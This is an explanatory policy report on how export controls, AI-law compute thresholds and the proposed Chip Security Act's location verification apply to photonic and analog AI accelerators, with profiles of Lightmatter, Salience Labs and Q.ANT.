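Chips have a separate entry, paragraph 3.A.1.a.9 of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022), whose full text is "Neural network integrated circuits". The entry has no threshold and does not require the circuits to be digital, and a note to its parent entry includes optical integrated circuits among the types covered. This is the broadest wording for analog accelerators on any of these lists. It would also cover phone chips if applied literally, so authorities presumably apply it much more narrowly.

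The United States no longer has this paragraph; its August 2026 text marks 3A001.a.9 as "[Reserved]", meaning empty. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records a new cross-reference there, so the EU still had the paragraph in late 2025. A photonic inference chip could therefore need a licence under this paragraph when exported from the EU but not from the United States.

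Another paragraph, 3A001.a.6, covers optical circuits for signal processing that have a laser diode, a light detector and waveguides all built in. Silicon emits light poorly, so photonic processors often use a separate laser instead of a built-in laser diode.

Converters may be a firmer basis for control. Paragraph 3A001.a.14 covers chips that convert analog signals to digital ones and then store or process the results. At 8 or 9 bits of resolution, the limit is 1.3 billion samples per second, and each ADC in the example mesh takes ten billion. If the ADCs produce 8-bit numbers and share a chip with memory or digital logic, that chip fits the paragraph's wording regardless of its TPP. Noise in the ADCs would not exempt the chip, because the paragraph does not measure resolution in effective bits.

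Moving the ADCs to their own chip would not help either, since 3A001.a.5 covers stand-alone ADCs above the same speed. 3A002.h extends similar limits to circuit boards and equipment, both in the US list and in the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025). A designer could avoid these limits by using 7-bit converters, or more converters running more slowly. In-memory chips generally have slow converters anyway, so this control mostly affects photonics. The drafters were probably thinking of radar and measuring instruments. Under a general note, a chip designed for one specific function in other equipment takes the status of that equipment, but a general-purpose accelerator may not qualify for that exemption.

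### The EU's new entry for AI chips

The EU has adopted the American wording. In November 2025 it created entries 3A501.a.16, for integrated circuits, and 4A507, for computers containing them. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes the additions as advanced computing chips such as field programmable logic devices, which customers can reconfigure after purchase. A further update took effect on 20 November 2026. Its additions include advanced computing chips with "one or more digital processing units", according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

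European exporters of analog accelerators may therefore face the same question about digital units as American exporters do, with 3A001.a.9 as a possible fallback. Member states can also add their own controls. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that Finland's national list covers high-performance chips such as GPUs and TPUs.

### A computer limit on which analog machines score zero

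Before the AI chip rules, the main measure of a computer's power in export law was adjusted peak performance (APP), and it still applies to digital computers under entry 4A003:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + W_n × R_n

Each R is a processor's peak rate of floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which handle lists of numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The US and Hong Kong limit is 70. R is zero for a processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

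An analog accelerator with 8-bit inputs therefore has an APP of zero, and so do a million of them together, although the digital processors in the same machine would still count. APP also understates what digital AI chips can do. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 54,000 but performs only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives it an APP of 1.2. It would take about 60 of them to reach the limit. APP was designed for scientific computing, such as weapons simulation, which needs high precision. It makes sense for APP to exclude analog machines with a few effective bits, but this also means it isn't a useful measure of AI performance.

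### Training thresholds and analog multiplications

Some AI laws regulate models according to the number of operations used to train them. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations".

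The definitions leave some doubt about whether an analog multiplication counts as an operation. The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment "involving floating-point numbers", which computers typically store as an integer scaled by an exponent. Light amplitudes and currents don't have that form. California's wording also covers integer operations, such as 8-bit arithmetic on a GPU, but a voltage isn't an integer either. The best argument for counting analog multiplications is that an analog array's inputs and outputs are digital, so the array performs an integer or floating-point calculation by unusual physical means. Courts would probably accept this argument, since otherwise a developer could train a very capable model and report almost no computation.

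New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, handled this better because it counted "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations only as examples.

The method of counting could still change the result. The Commission's 2025 guidelines allow developers to estimate training compute in two ways. One multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the average utilisation. The other is based on the model itself, and uses about 6 operations per parameter per training token for a standard language model, so a model with 300 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

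Suppose analog arrays do 90 percent of this work and recover precision by splitting numbers, as described earlier, so that each multiplication in the model takes four analog multiplications.

| What counts | Operations | Over the EU threshold? | Over California's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital operations only | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Operations in the model's mathematics | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
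| Every physical operation, digital or analog | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The middle row is the most defensible because it corresponds to the Commission's model-based method, which gives the same answer whichever machine did the work. The chip-based method depends on the manufacturer's advertised peak speed, which for analog hardware could be either the raw rate or the rate after splitting. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities, so a low count would not guarantee an exemption.

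Inference-only chips can contribute to these totals too. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from their scores. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference. The guidelines also count computation used to produce synthetic training data. A developer could generate both the attempts and the synthetic data on analog machines while GPUs adjusted the weights.

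### Definitions by equivalence to a GPU

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The draft would require AI chips to be in monitored facilities once a cluster exceeds the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s. It defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second, or a TPP of 15,840. For training limits, it counts operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in whatever format the machine uses, whichever total is higher.

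This avoids the phrase "digital processing unit", and an analog chip can qualify on speed alone. The hypothetical hybrid chip from the previous section has a TPP of 5,760 if all its units count, or 0.36 of an H100. At that rating, 44 of them would reach the 16-H100 limit exactly, and a 45th would exceed it.

Like the TPP formula, the conversion ignores noise. If the hybrid's analog arrays delivered only five effective bits and a regulator scored them as 5-bit units, its TPP would drop to 3,660 and it would take 70 chips to exceed the limit. A regulator could avoid choosing a bit length by measuring how fast a machine runs a standard set of AI models at a fixed accuracy and comparing the result with an H100. That would treat digital and analog hardware alike, but officials would need working machines to test, whereas they can calculate TPP from a datasheet.

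## The Chip Security Act: a location check tied to the export category

The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, is the main US proposal for location verification. It would apply to products in 3A090 and a few related entries of the export control list. The bill has no performance formula of its own, so a chip outside those entries would probably be exempt from the location check too. In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill.

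### From a check on every chip to a choice of methods

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced, is meant to expose smuggling. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered product before export. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a product was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Commerce would also have a year to study further mechanisms, such as ways to check what a chip is computing or to change how a smuggled chip works. It would then have two more years to require those it considered appropriate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025),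 which Bill Huizenga of Michigan sponsored, has the same deadlines and definitions.

Later versions gave exporters more ways to comply. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text proposed that July, listed on-site audits and company certifications as alternatives to a network check. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute by 42 votes to 0 (Congress Docket, *Various Measures*, 2026). According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee doubled the 2025 text's main deadline to a year. Rehman also objects that the audits are only "periodic", which could give a data centre time to hide a problem before the auditors arrive. Network checks are less exposed to this because a server can run them at any time.

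The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the defence bill in June, would require Commerce to first study possible mechanisms and their costs. Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027 and the final rule at the end of that year. The rule would have to follow the report's recommendations, so a sceptical assessment could lead to a weak requirement.

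| Version | What exporters would need | Deadline | Stronger mechanisms later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate and House, May 2025 | Location verification on the product | 180 days | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate, within about 3 years |
| House committee, March 2026 | Audits, network checks or another approved mechanism | 1 year | At Commerce's discretion, within about 4 years |
| Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 | Similar options, chosen after an assessment | 1 year | At Commerce's discretion, within about 4 years |

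The June text also lets Commerce waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Commerce would have to find that the requirements unduly burden US competitiveness and conflict with national security interests. It would also have to find that its other export powers could not deal with a large supply of foreign chips that are not subject to them.

### The defence bill in December 2026

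Supporters had also tried to add the Act to the previous year's defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft, but the bill became law without the Act.

The House passed its latest defence bill on 22 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), but the final wording depended on talks with the Senate. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The group consists of the Chip Security Act, a second bill that would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and a third on chipmaking equipment. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell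 Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

Negotiators had not released the combined text by 4 December. Faisal describes the location bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which fits the 2026 versions better than the original. The Act's chances looked good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but both chambers still had to vote on the final package and the president had to sign it.

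### Which chips would carry the duty

The 2025 texts define a "covered integrated circuit product" by its place on the export list. A chip is covered if it falls under 3A090 or 3A001.z, and a computer or other product is covered if it falls under 4A090 or 4A003.z. The ".z" paragraphs are for goods that belong in an older entry but also reach the AI chip limits. The definition also includes products whose classification number is "a successor or substantially similar" to one of these four.

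Under that definition, a chip outside 3A090 and the related entries needs no location check, however fast it is. The analog-only accelerator from the earlier example would normally fall under the less restrictive entry 3A991.p, so its maker could ship it to Malaysia without one. Congress more likely meant the phrase "substantially similar" to cover renumbered entries than to cover 3A991.p. Both 3A090 and 3A991.p cover fast chips, but 3A991.p has a far lower threshold, so including it would require location checks on a vast range of ordinary electronics.

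Tying the location duty to the export list also makes the gap easy to close. If BIS restored its 2022 clause for analog units, without the old condition about links, the same accelerator would fall under 3A090, and the location duty would apply to it without a new statute. BIS could cover the hybrid version more easily, by publishing guidance that all the units on a chip count.

No version of the bill names 4A004.z, the paragraph for optical and neural computers. The omission is probably minor. 4A004.z is the optical counterpart of 4A003.z, which covers digital computers, so it could well count as "substantially similar". Today's hybrid photonic machines are probably outside 4A004 anyway.

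The June 2026 amendment is broader. It lists 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z (for encryption products) and "related" .z numbers, which should include 4A004.z, and then adds "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". Because this phrase refers to items rather than classification numbers, Commerce could apply the duty to an analog accelerator that does a GPU's work but is not in 3A090. An exporter could reply that a chip that only runs models is not equivalent to one that also trains them. Commerce might avoid that argument by enforcing only the listed numbers, which exporters can check in advance.

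The amendment also directs Commerce to keep adjusting the definition, but only to keep it limited to data-centre products. It exempts central processing units, and network switch chips whose dominant function is routing traffic. An optical switch that moves data between GPUs would therefore be exempt, but a photonic processor for data centres would not.

### How reply times reveal a location

Satellite navigation is a poor fit for this task. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that GPS signals are open to spoofing and often cannot get through data-centre walls. The usual alternative is to time a message. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends the result back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the time limits how far away it can be:

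maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for a distance of up to 100 kilometres. If a chip in southern Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away, or 1,500 if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

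Congestion or slow equipment can only make a chip look farther away than it is. That can cause false alarms, but it can't make a chip in Beijing appear to be in Singapore. A smuggler could put a relay next to the server, but the relay would have to wait for the real chip to sign each random number. To defeat the check, the smuggler would have to obtain the key or leave behind the part that holds it.

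*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concludes that software-only checks of this kind look feasible and fairly cheap. They are much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export enforcement. They work only if the chip can already store a key securely.

Nvidia has developed an optional location tool that uses the confidential-computing features of its recent GPUs, which protect data and prove a chip's identity, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer and a co-sponsor of the bill, told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that, by Foster's account, Nvidia's representatives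 said privately that the company could do the tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had called the mandates "potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia partly answered that objection on 30 November, when it said it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its monitoring software, according to Faisal. This is good evidence that location tracking is feasible on GPUs, but it is little evidence about whether it would be feasible on a start-up's first photonic card.

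### The parts an optical or analog card already has

The optical mesh or memory array cannot compute the digital signature used in the location check. A signature requires exact arithmetic on numbers hundreds of bits long, and a single wrong bit makes it invalid, so an array with five or even ten effective bits is not precise enough. But a working accelerator card also needs digital circuits, and these can handle the check.

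*The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper supporting the bill by ASF and GeoComply, which sells location-checking software, bases its scheme on a "root of trust" with a key that nobody can extract. On a GPU, this is a small protected block on the main die. On an optical or analog card, the natural place for it is the digital controller. If the controller has no such block, the manufacturer can add a small security chip to the board, similar to the ones in most laptops. This requires a new board but no change to the optics or the memory array.

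The controller also has to check the manufacturer's signature on its firmware before running it. Otherwise an owner could install firmware that copies the key or keeps reporting an accelerator as present after someone has removed it. This kind of secure boot is common in ordinary microcontrollers, but a maker that had built only laboratory boards might have left it out.

The card doesn't need its own network connection, because the host computer can relay messages. If the host adds 50 microseconds, the maximum distance grows by only 5 kilometres. But a small controller without dedicated cryptographic circuits may need tens of milliseconds to sign a message, and a delay of 20 milliseconds adds 2,000 kilometres, which would make the Singapore test useless. Either the controller needs a faster signing circuit, or the protocol has to leave the signature out of the timed part. To leave it out,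 the card first commits to a secret value, then answers the server's challenge with a quick calculation on that value, and signs a record of the exchange afterwards.

### Tying the key to the multiplier

A location check shows where the key is. In a GPU, the key is on the same piece of silicon as the circuits that do the multiplying, but on an optical or analog card it may be on a separate part. If a photonic card's key is on its controller, a smuggler might be able to leave the controller running in Malaysia and use the optical chip in China with a new one. The smuggler would also need new converters and calibration software, which is a lot of work for a few cards but might be worthwhile for thousands.

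The location check is weakest if the key is in the host server, since anyone can move a plug-in card to another machine. It is strongest if the controller and the analog engine share a die or a package that is hard to take apart. If BIS later extended the rule, a designer who had put the analog engine in its own package to stay outside 3A090 would also have made the check easier to defeat.

Many photonic dies contain no transistors, so they cannot store a key or sign anything themselves. Their manufacturing flaws might identify them instead, because the errors in a chip's couplers or memory cells form a pattern that is difficult to copy. The controller could compare the errors it measures during calibration with a stored record, and withhold its signature if the pattern no longer matched. Researchers have long studied identifying chips this way, but heat and ageing change the pattern, so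 a manufacturer would have to show that the test could determine whether the original chip had aged or was missing.

The digital side needs less invention. Caliptra, an open design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched in 2022, gives chip designers a ready-made root of trust for any data-centre processor. An industry standard called SPDM lets a host check a device's identity and firmware. Engineers at Microsoft and the British company Graphcore also built experimental support for attestation into Graphcore's IPU, a digital AI accelerator that is not a GPU. In their tests, the security features slowed training by less than 5 percent. These projects protect data and software and do not measure location, but they supply the identity and firmware checks that a timed reply depends on.

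A maker of optical or analog cards would still have to write the location firmware, record each card's key at the factory and arrange access to landmark servers. These costs are mostly fixed, so they are a heavier burden for a company that exports 500 cards than for Nvidia. The 2025 texts require location verification on the product itself, which would leave such a company little choice. Under the June 2026 amendment, the company could instead have its customers' sites audited, which works for any hardware and for data centres with no outside network connection. An operator could also attest that it still controls every card, provided it is a US company, a subsidiary of one or an entity that Commerce considers reliable.

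The amendment also says that it does not direct Commerce to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. Commerce would therefore probably accept audits or attestations for a photonic card that had no safe place for a key. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of verification methods that could be in place within about a year, the same time the amendment gives Commerce to issue its final rule.

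## Lightmatter: a working photonic processor from a company that sells interconnect

Lightmatter, which three MIT researchers founded in 2017, has built a photonic processor that runs ordinary neural networks. The company described it in "Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration", published in *Nature* in April 2025. The processor is probably too slow to need a licence under 3A090, however one reads "digital processing unit". Lightmatter does not plan to bring photonic computing to market before 2030 and for now sells optical interconnect.

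### The package and its speed

The processor has six chips in one package, with 50 billion transistors and a million photonic components, according to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025). The review *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) describes four of the chips as photonic cores, each with a 128 × 128 interferometer mesh, and the other two as digital control chips made at 12 nanometres. Each core measures 14 by 24.96 millimetres (Dumé, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, 2025), so the four together take up about 1,400 square millimetres.

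The package performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. It uses adaptive block floating-point, a number format in which each group of numbers shares one scale factor set by the largest number in the group. The optics multiply the scaled numbers, and digital circuits then restore the scale. "16-bit" refers to the format, not the number of effective bits at the output.

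The throughput figure also implies a rough clock speed. The four meshes hold 4 × 128², or 65,536, weights at a time. Each mesh therefore takes in a billion input lists per second if Lightmatter counts a multiply-accumulate as one operation, or half a billion if it counts it as two, as chip makers usually do. Both rates are a tenth or less of the ten billion lists per second assumed for the example mesh earlier.

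An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 15 times as many as Lightmatter's processor, on one die of 814 square millimetres. Per unit of area, the H100 is about 26 times faster than the photonic cores. Interferometers are far larger than transistors, and at these clock speeds computing with light does not make up for the difference in size.

Lightmatter's package is no better on energy use. It delivers about 0.8 trillion operations per watt, roughly the same as Nvidia's A100 from 2020, while an H100 at its full 700 watts delivers about 1.4 trillion. The review's table lists a higher figure for Lightmatter, 65.5 trillion operations per watt. This must be an error, because the review's text gives 65.5 trillion as the throughput at 78 watts. Lightmatter's roadmap, *Building What Comes Next*, advertises 262 trillion operations per watt, about 300 times what the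 published throughput and power imply, so that figure can't describe the whole package as built.

In heise's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*, Mario Chemnitz of the University of Jena, an outside expert, gave a much more favourable comparison, putting the processor at three times the speed of an A100 and about level with an H100. This is hard to reconcile with the processor's 65.5 trillion operations per second, about a fifth of the A100's 16-bit rate. Chemnitz may have been comparing the delay on a single small task, where optics do well. He also said that Lightmatter had not disclosed enough for a conclusive evaluation.

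### Accuracy on small models

Lightmatter ran its test models without retraining them for the hardware, which makes the results more convincing than most earlier photonic demonstrations. ResNet, an image classifier, scored 86.4 percent on the small pictures in CIFAR-10 and 79.3 to 79.7 percent on the larger ImageNet set, according to the review. BERT-tiny, a miniature language model, scored 83.2 percent at judging whether film reviews were positive, but only 12 on a question-answering test. The processor also played the Atari games Beamrider and Pac-Man, outlined animals in photographs, and generated Shakespeare-style text with NanoGPT, a small model.

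The company describes these accuracies as approaching those of 32-bit digital systems. This description fits the image results better than the question-answering results. According to heise, the processor reached 90 percent of a conventional processor's accuracy on image classification but just under 30 percent on natural-language questions. The gap probably reflects how much error each task tolerates. A classifier only has to give the right label the highest score, whereas this kind of question answering has to identify the exact words where the answer starts and ends in a passage.

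These models are also far smaller than frontier models. BERT-tiny has about 4.4 million weights, so the package would have to load its meshes about 67 times to go through the whole model once. A model with a trillion weights would take about 15 million loads. Errors can build up from layer to layer in a large model, and good results on a small classifier are weak evidence of how much they would.

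### The processor under the export formula

Multiplying 65.5 trillion operations by 16 bits gives a TPP of about 1,050. This is 22 percent of the 4,800 threshold and below 1,600, the lowest TPP at which either tier of 3A090 can apply. It is less than 1 percent of a Rubin's 140,000. Lightmatter has shown a rack of eight servers with up to eight processors each. A full rack of 64 would have a TPP of about 67,000, less than half that of one Rubin. Matching Huawei's data centre at Horinger would take about 1.2 million packages.

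If the 65.5 trillion operations are multiply-accumulates, the TPP doubles to about 2,100, because the formula counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The package would then be outside 3A090 only if its performance density were below 3.2. The two digital chips are made at 12 nanometres, where transistors are normally non-planar, so their area counts towards performance density. Lightmatter does not say how large the chips are, but foundries fit roughly 35 million transistors into a square millimetre at this node. If nearly all of the package's 50 billion transistors are on the digital chips, the chips cover about 1,400 square millimetres and the density is about 1.5, so the package would probably still be outside the entry.

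Larger meshes would change this. Dumé reports that the team says the architecture could scale to 512 × 512 units on a single die, 16 times as many as in one of today's cores. The table assumes the same clock speed and counts every processing unit, including analog ones.

| Configuration | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Position under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's package | 65.5 | 1,050 | Outside |
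| Today's package, if 65.5 trillion are multiply-accumulates | 131 | 2,100 | Probably outside |
| One 512 × 512 core | 262 | 4,200 | Depends on density, probably inside |
| Four 512 × 512 cores | 1,050 | 16,800 | Strictest tier |

A package with four of the larger cores would slightly exceed an H100, and the reading of 3A090 would then matter. Such a package would be difficult to build because light would cross up to four times as many interferometers, with losses growing at each one, and the package would need four times as many converters.

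For now, the processor would usually fall under 3A991.p, so the location check in the Chip Security Act would probably not apply to it.

### The tests for foundries

The attestation rule for foundries instead starts from how a chip is made. Under the rule as BIS first issued it in January 2025, foundries had to presume that 3A090 covers a logic die made at 16 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. One way to rebut the presumption was to show that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

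Lightmatter's digital chips meet the node test, and the package has 50 billion transistors. The company does not say how many are on the photonic cores, but the digital chips would fall below 30 billion only if the photonic cores held more than 20 billion. That is unlikely, because those dies consist mostly of waveguides and analog circuits. A foundry would therefore have to presume that the package needs a licence until an approved designer supplied a performance statement showing its low TPP.

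The 2023 warning sign would not cover the same package if a Chinese company ordered it, because the package is right at the limit of 50 billion transistors and none of its six chips is high-bandwidth memory. The 2025 presumption is the better safeguard for hybrid photonic machines, since it applies to the digital chips they need whether or not anyone has settled how to score the optics.

### Why Lightmatter sells links

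In the foreword to its announcement of the processor, Lightmatter describes the work as a look ahead at what may come. It says the problem to solve today is "interconnecting millions of chips" and that it is fully committed to solving it. The company presented its photonic accelerator, Envise, in 2020 and its interconnect, Passage, a year later. According to Moyer, in *Lightmatter Connects Chiplets Optically*, the company turned to interconnect after finding in its computing work that the links between processors were holding back further gains.

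Nearly all of Lightmatter's products since then have been for moving data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes them as "overwhelmingly on the interconnect side". The Passage M1000, for example, is an optical base layer on which a customer can mount many processor dies. It carries 114 terabits per second, or about 14 terabytes, roughly two-thirds of the rate at which a Rubin reads from its own memory. In October 2026, Lightmatter (2026) added optics that sit in the same package as a chip and a new line of external lasers. The company's roadmap lists versions of Passage for 2026 through 2028 and does not list Envise again until "2030+".

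Interconnect is also an easier product to build with light. A link carries digital data, so its receiver only has to distinguish two or four levels of brightness, and error correction repairs occasional mistakes. A photonic multiplier with eight effective bits has to resolve 256 levels at its output without error correction. A data-centre operator can also add optical links while keeping its GPUs and software, whereas a photonic processor has to compete with the GPU.

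Manufacturing does not seem to be the main obstacle. According to Dumé, Lightmatter made the chips with standard CMOS processes, which foundries already use for ordinary electronics. A buyer willing to pay for photonic processors could probably have them made in some volume, but would have little reason to when their throughput is one-fifteenth of an H100's.

### Salience Labs and the wider turn

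Salience Labs, a spin-out from the universities of Oxford and Münster, made a similar change. When it raised $11.5 million in seed funding, it planned a processor that would combine a photonic chip with standard electronics. The processor would run at tens of gigahertz, process up to 64 lists of numbers in one beam of light, and bring "exascale compute" to AI. In October 2026, Salience Labs (2026) announced $125 million in funding for optical circuit switches that connect thousands of GPUs across several racks. The chip makers AMD and Intel invested through their venture arms.

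An ordinary network switch converts incoming light into electrical signals, works out where the data should go, and converts the signals back into light. An optical circuit switch avoids these conversions by setting up a path and letting the light pass straight through, but it has to change its paths whenever the traffic pattern changes. *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch* (Morgan, 2026) puts the time this takes at several milliseconds for switches with moving mirrors and under 300 microseconds for the kind of on-chip switch that Salience is probably using.

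Morgan notes the irony that this switch came out of research towards a photonic computer. Salience has not disclosed how the switch works, but Morgan lists the Mach–Zehnder interferometer, the building block of Lightmatter's meshes, as one possibility. An interferometer is much easier to use as a switch than as a multiplier, because a switch needs only the two phase settings that send all the light to one exit or the other, while a multiplier needs hundreds of settings in between and has to hold them steady.

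Salience is still at an early stage. It showed a 64-port switch in September 2026 but has named no customer and given no date for the 128- and 256-port versions, according to *Salience Labs raises $125M for optical AI switches, then expands in California* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its chief executive, Vaysh Kewada, told Morgan that the company chose switching because many others were already working on getting data from the chip onto the fibre. Her reason explains why Salience chose switches over other networking products better than it explains why the company gave up on a processor.

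PsiQuantum, which is building a quantum computer that works with light, is a looser parallel. It has found a second use for its components but has not left computing. In October 2026 it showed a laboratory prototype of an optical switch for AI data centres. The prototype has eight ports, while Google's mirror switches have 136 (Downing, 2026, *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*).

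Investors have put far more into companies that worked on links from the start. Lumilens launched in August 2026 with $900 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Optical networking startup Lumilens launches with $900M in funding* (2026), or more than $700 million, according to Stanciuc. It already supplies a large cloud company. iPronics (2026) raised $125 million for optical switches in September, with Nvidia among the investors. Together with Salience, that is about a billion dollars in three months. These examples don't cover all photonics funding, but they make it likely that most of the money is going into links. The market is large enough to attract it. Salience cites a forecast by the research firm Dell'Oro that spending on switches inside AI clusters will approach $1 trillion between 2026 and 2030.

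### Stronger clusters, and clusters of weaker chips

Most of these links will connect chips that 3A090 already covers. Nvidia and AMD are investing in optical switching to make large clusters of their own GPUs work better, and Google uses optical switches to join up to 9,216 of its TPUs into one system. A GPU that spends less time waiting for data does more useful work at the same TPP. The shift to interconnect therefore increases the computing power of licensed chips and draws engineers and money away from processors that might fall outside 3A090.

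But optical links may also help clusters of weaker chips, which may gain more from them. If ten slow chips do the work of one fast chip, they have to send each other results that the fast chip would have kept on its own die. Better links reduce this communication overhead. 3A090 no longer has a condition about link speed, so the improvement does not affect whether a chip falls under it.

Linking chips weak enough to escape 3A090 entirely brings only a limited gain. A system the size of Google's largest, with 9,216 chips at a TPP of 1,500 each, would total about 13.8 million TPP. Even with perfect links, that equals 99 Rubins, or less than a rack and a half. An operator would need hundreds of such systems to match one frontier data centre, and would have to power and maintain millions of chips.

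The stronger case concerns chips that exceed the thresholds but need no US licence because China makes them for itself. Huawei's 2025 CloudMatrix 384 system uses optical links to join 384 of its Ascend processors, each well behind Nvidia's best. It has more raw 16-bit throughput than the 72-GPU Nvidia rack of its time, though it uses several times as much electricity. Optics that connect digital chips are already useful to Chinese developers in a way that Lightmatter's photonic processor is not.

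## Q.ANT and Neurophos: a small processor in use and a large one announced

Lightmatter and Salience Labs have turned to moving data, but other start-ups still plan to multiply with light. Q.ANT, a German company, has photonic processors running in several European computing centres. Neurophos, an American company, raised $110 million in January 2026 for a chip that it expects to outperform GPUs by up to a hundred times. Q.ANT's processor is tens of thousands of times too slow to reach the threshold in 3A090. The Neurophos chip would far exceed that threshold even at a small fraction of its expected speed, and whether 3A090 covered it would then depend on what "digital processing unit" means.

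### A card that multiplies in lithium niobate

Trumpf, a German maker of industrial lasers, spun out Q.ANT in 2018. Q.ANT's current product, the NPU Gen 2, is a card that plugs into an ordinary server. Its optical circuits use a thin film of lithium niobate on a silicon wafer. An electric field changes the speed of light in this material, so a voltage can replace the heater used in many silicon designs. According to Q.ANT's data sheet *The Photonic AI Accelerator* (2026), the material allows switching at a few tens of gigahertz. That is more than 100,000 times faster than a heater that takes ten microseconds to settle.

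In the data sheet's example of a multiplication, laser light passes through two Mach–Zehnder interferometers and then reaches a detector. The first interferometer dims the light according to one number and the second dims the remainder according to the other, so the light that arrives represents their product. Weights can change as quickly as inputs, which avoids the slow weight loading of a heated mesh. But if the chip handles whole matrices this way, it loses the main advantage of a mesh, because each multiplication needs its own converted numbers. A 128 × 128 mesh performs 16,384 multiplications with 256 conversions.

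Q.ANT makes the optical chips itself, on a former research line at the Institute for Microelectronics Stuttgart. Peddie reports in *Remember optical computing?* that the company reused equipment from the 90-nanometre era, spent €14 million on new machinery and processes, and can start 1,000 wafers a year. The card has no HBM, because the host server's ordinary memory holds the weights. The optical part therefore doesn't depend on TSMC's advanced factories or the three HBM makers, the bottlenecks that make most AI chips easy to regulate.

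Most of the customers so far are research centres. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich received its first Q.ANT server in July 2025 and later added the second generation, and the Jülich centre also has one. A test system at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology began operation in August 2026, with about €4.3 million in federal funding, according to KIT's *Turbo Computing with Light Saves Time and Energy* (2026). Researchers there are still working out which applications suit the optical processors. The first commercial orders came from IONOS, a German cloud company, in May 2026.

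### Eight billion operations per second

Q.ANT's data sheet gives the card's throughput as 8 GOPS, or 8 billion operations per second, and its power as 150 watts. The card works with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Its TPP depends slightly on what Q.ANT counts as an operation:

multiply-accumulate counted as two operations: 0.008 trillion × 16 bits = 0.128

multiply-accumulate counted as one: 2 × 0.008 trillion × 16 bits = 0.256

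By the first count, 37,500 cards would reach a TPP of 4,800, and about 1.1 million would match one Nvidia Rubin. Peddie puts the pilot line's capacity at 50,000 to 60,000 chips a year. If each card holds one chip, a year's production would have less than half the TPP of one H100.

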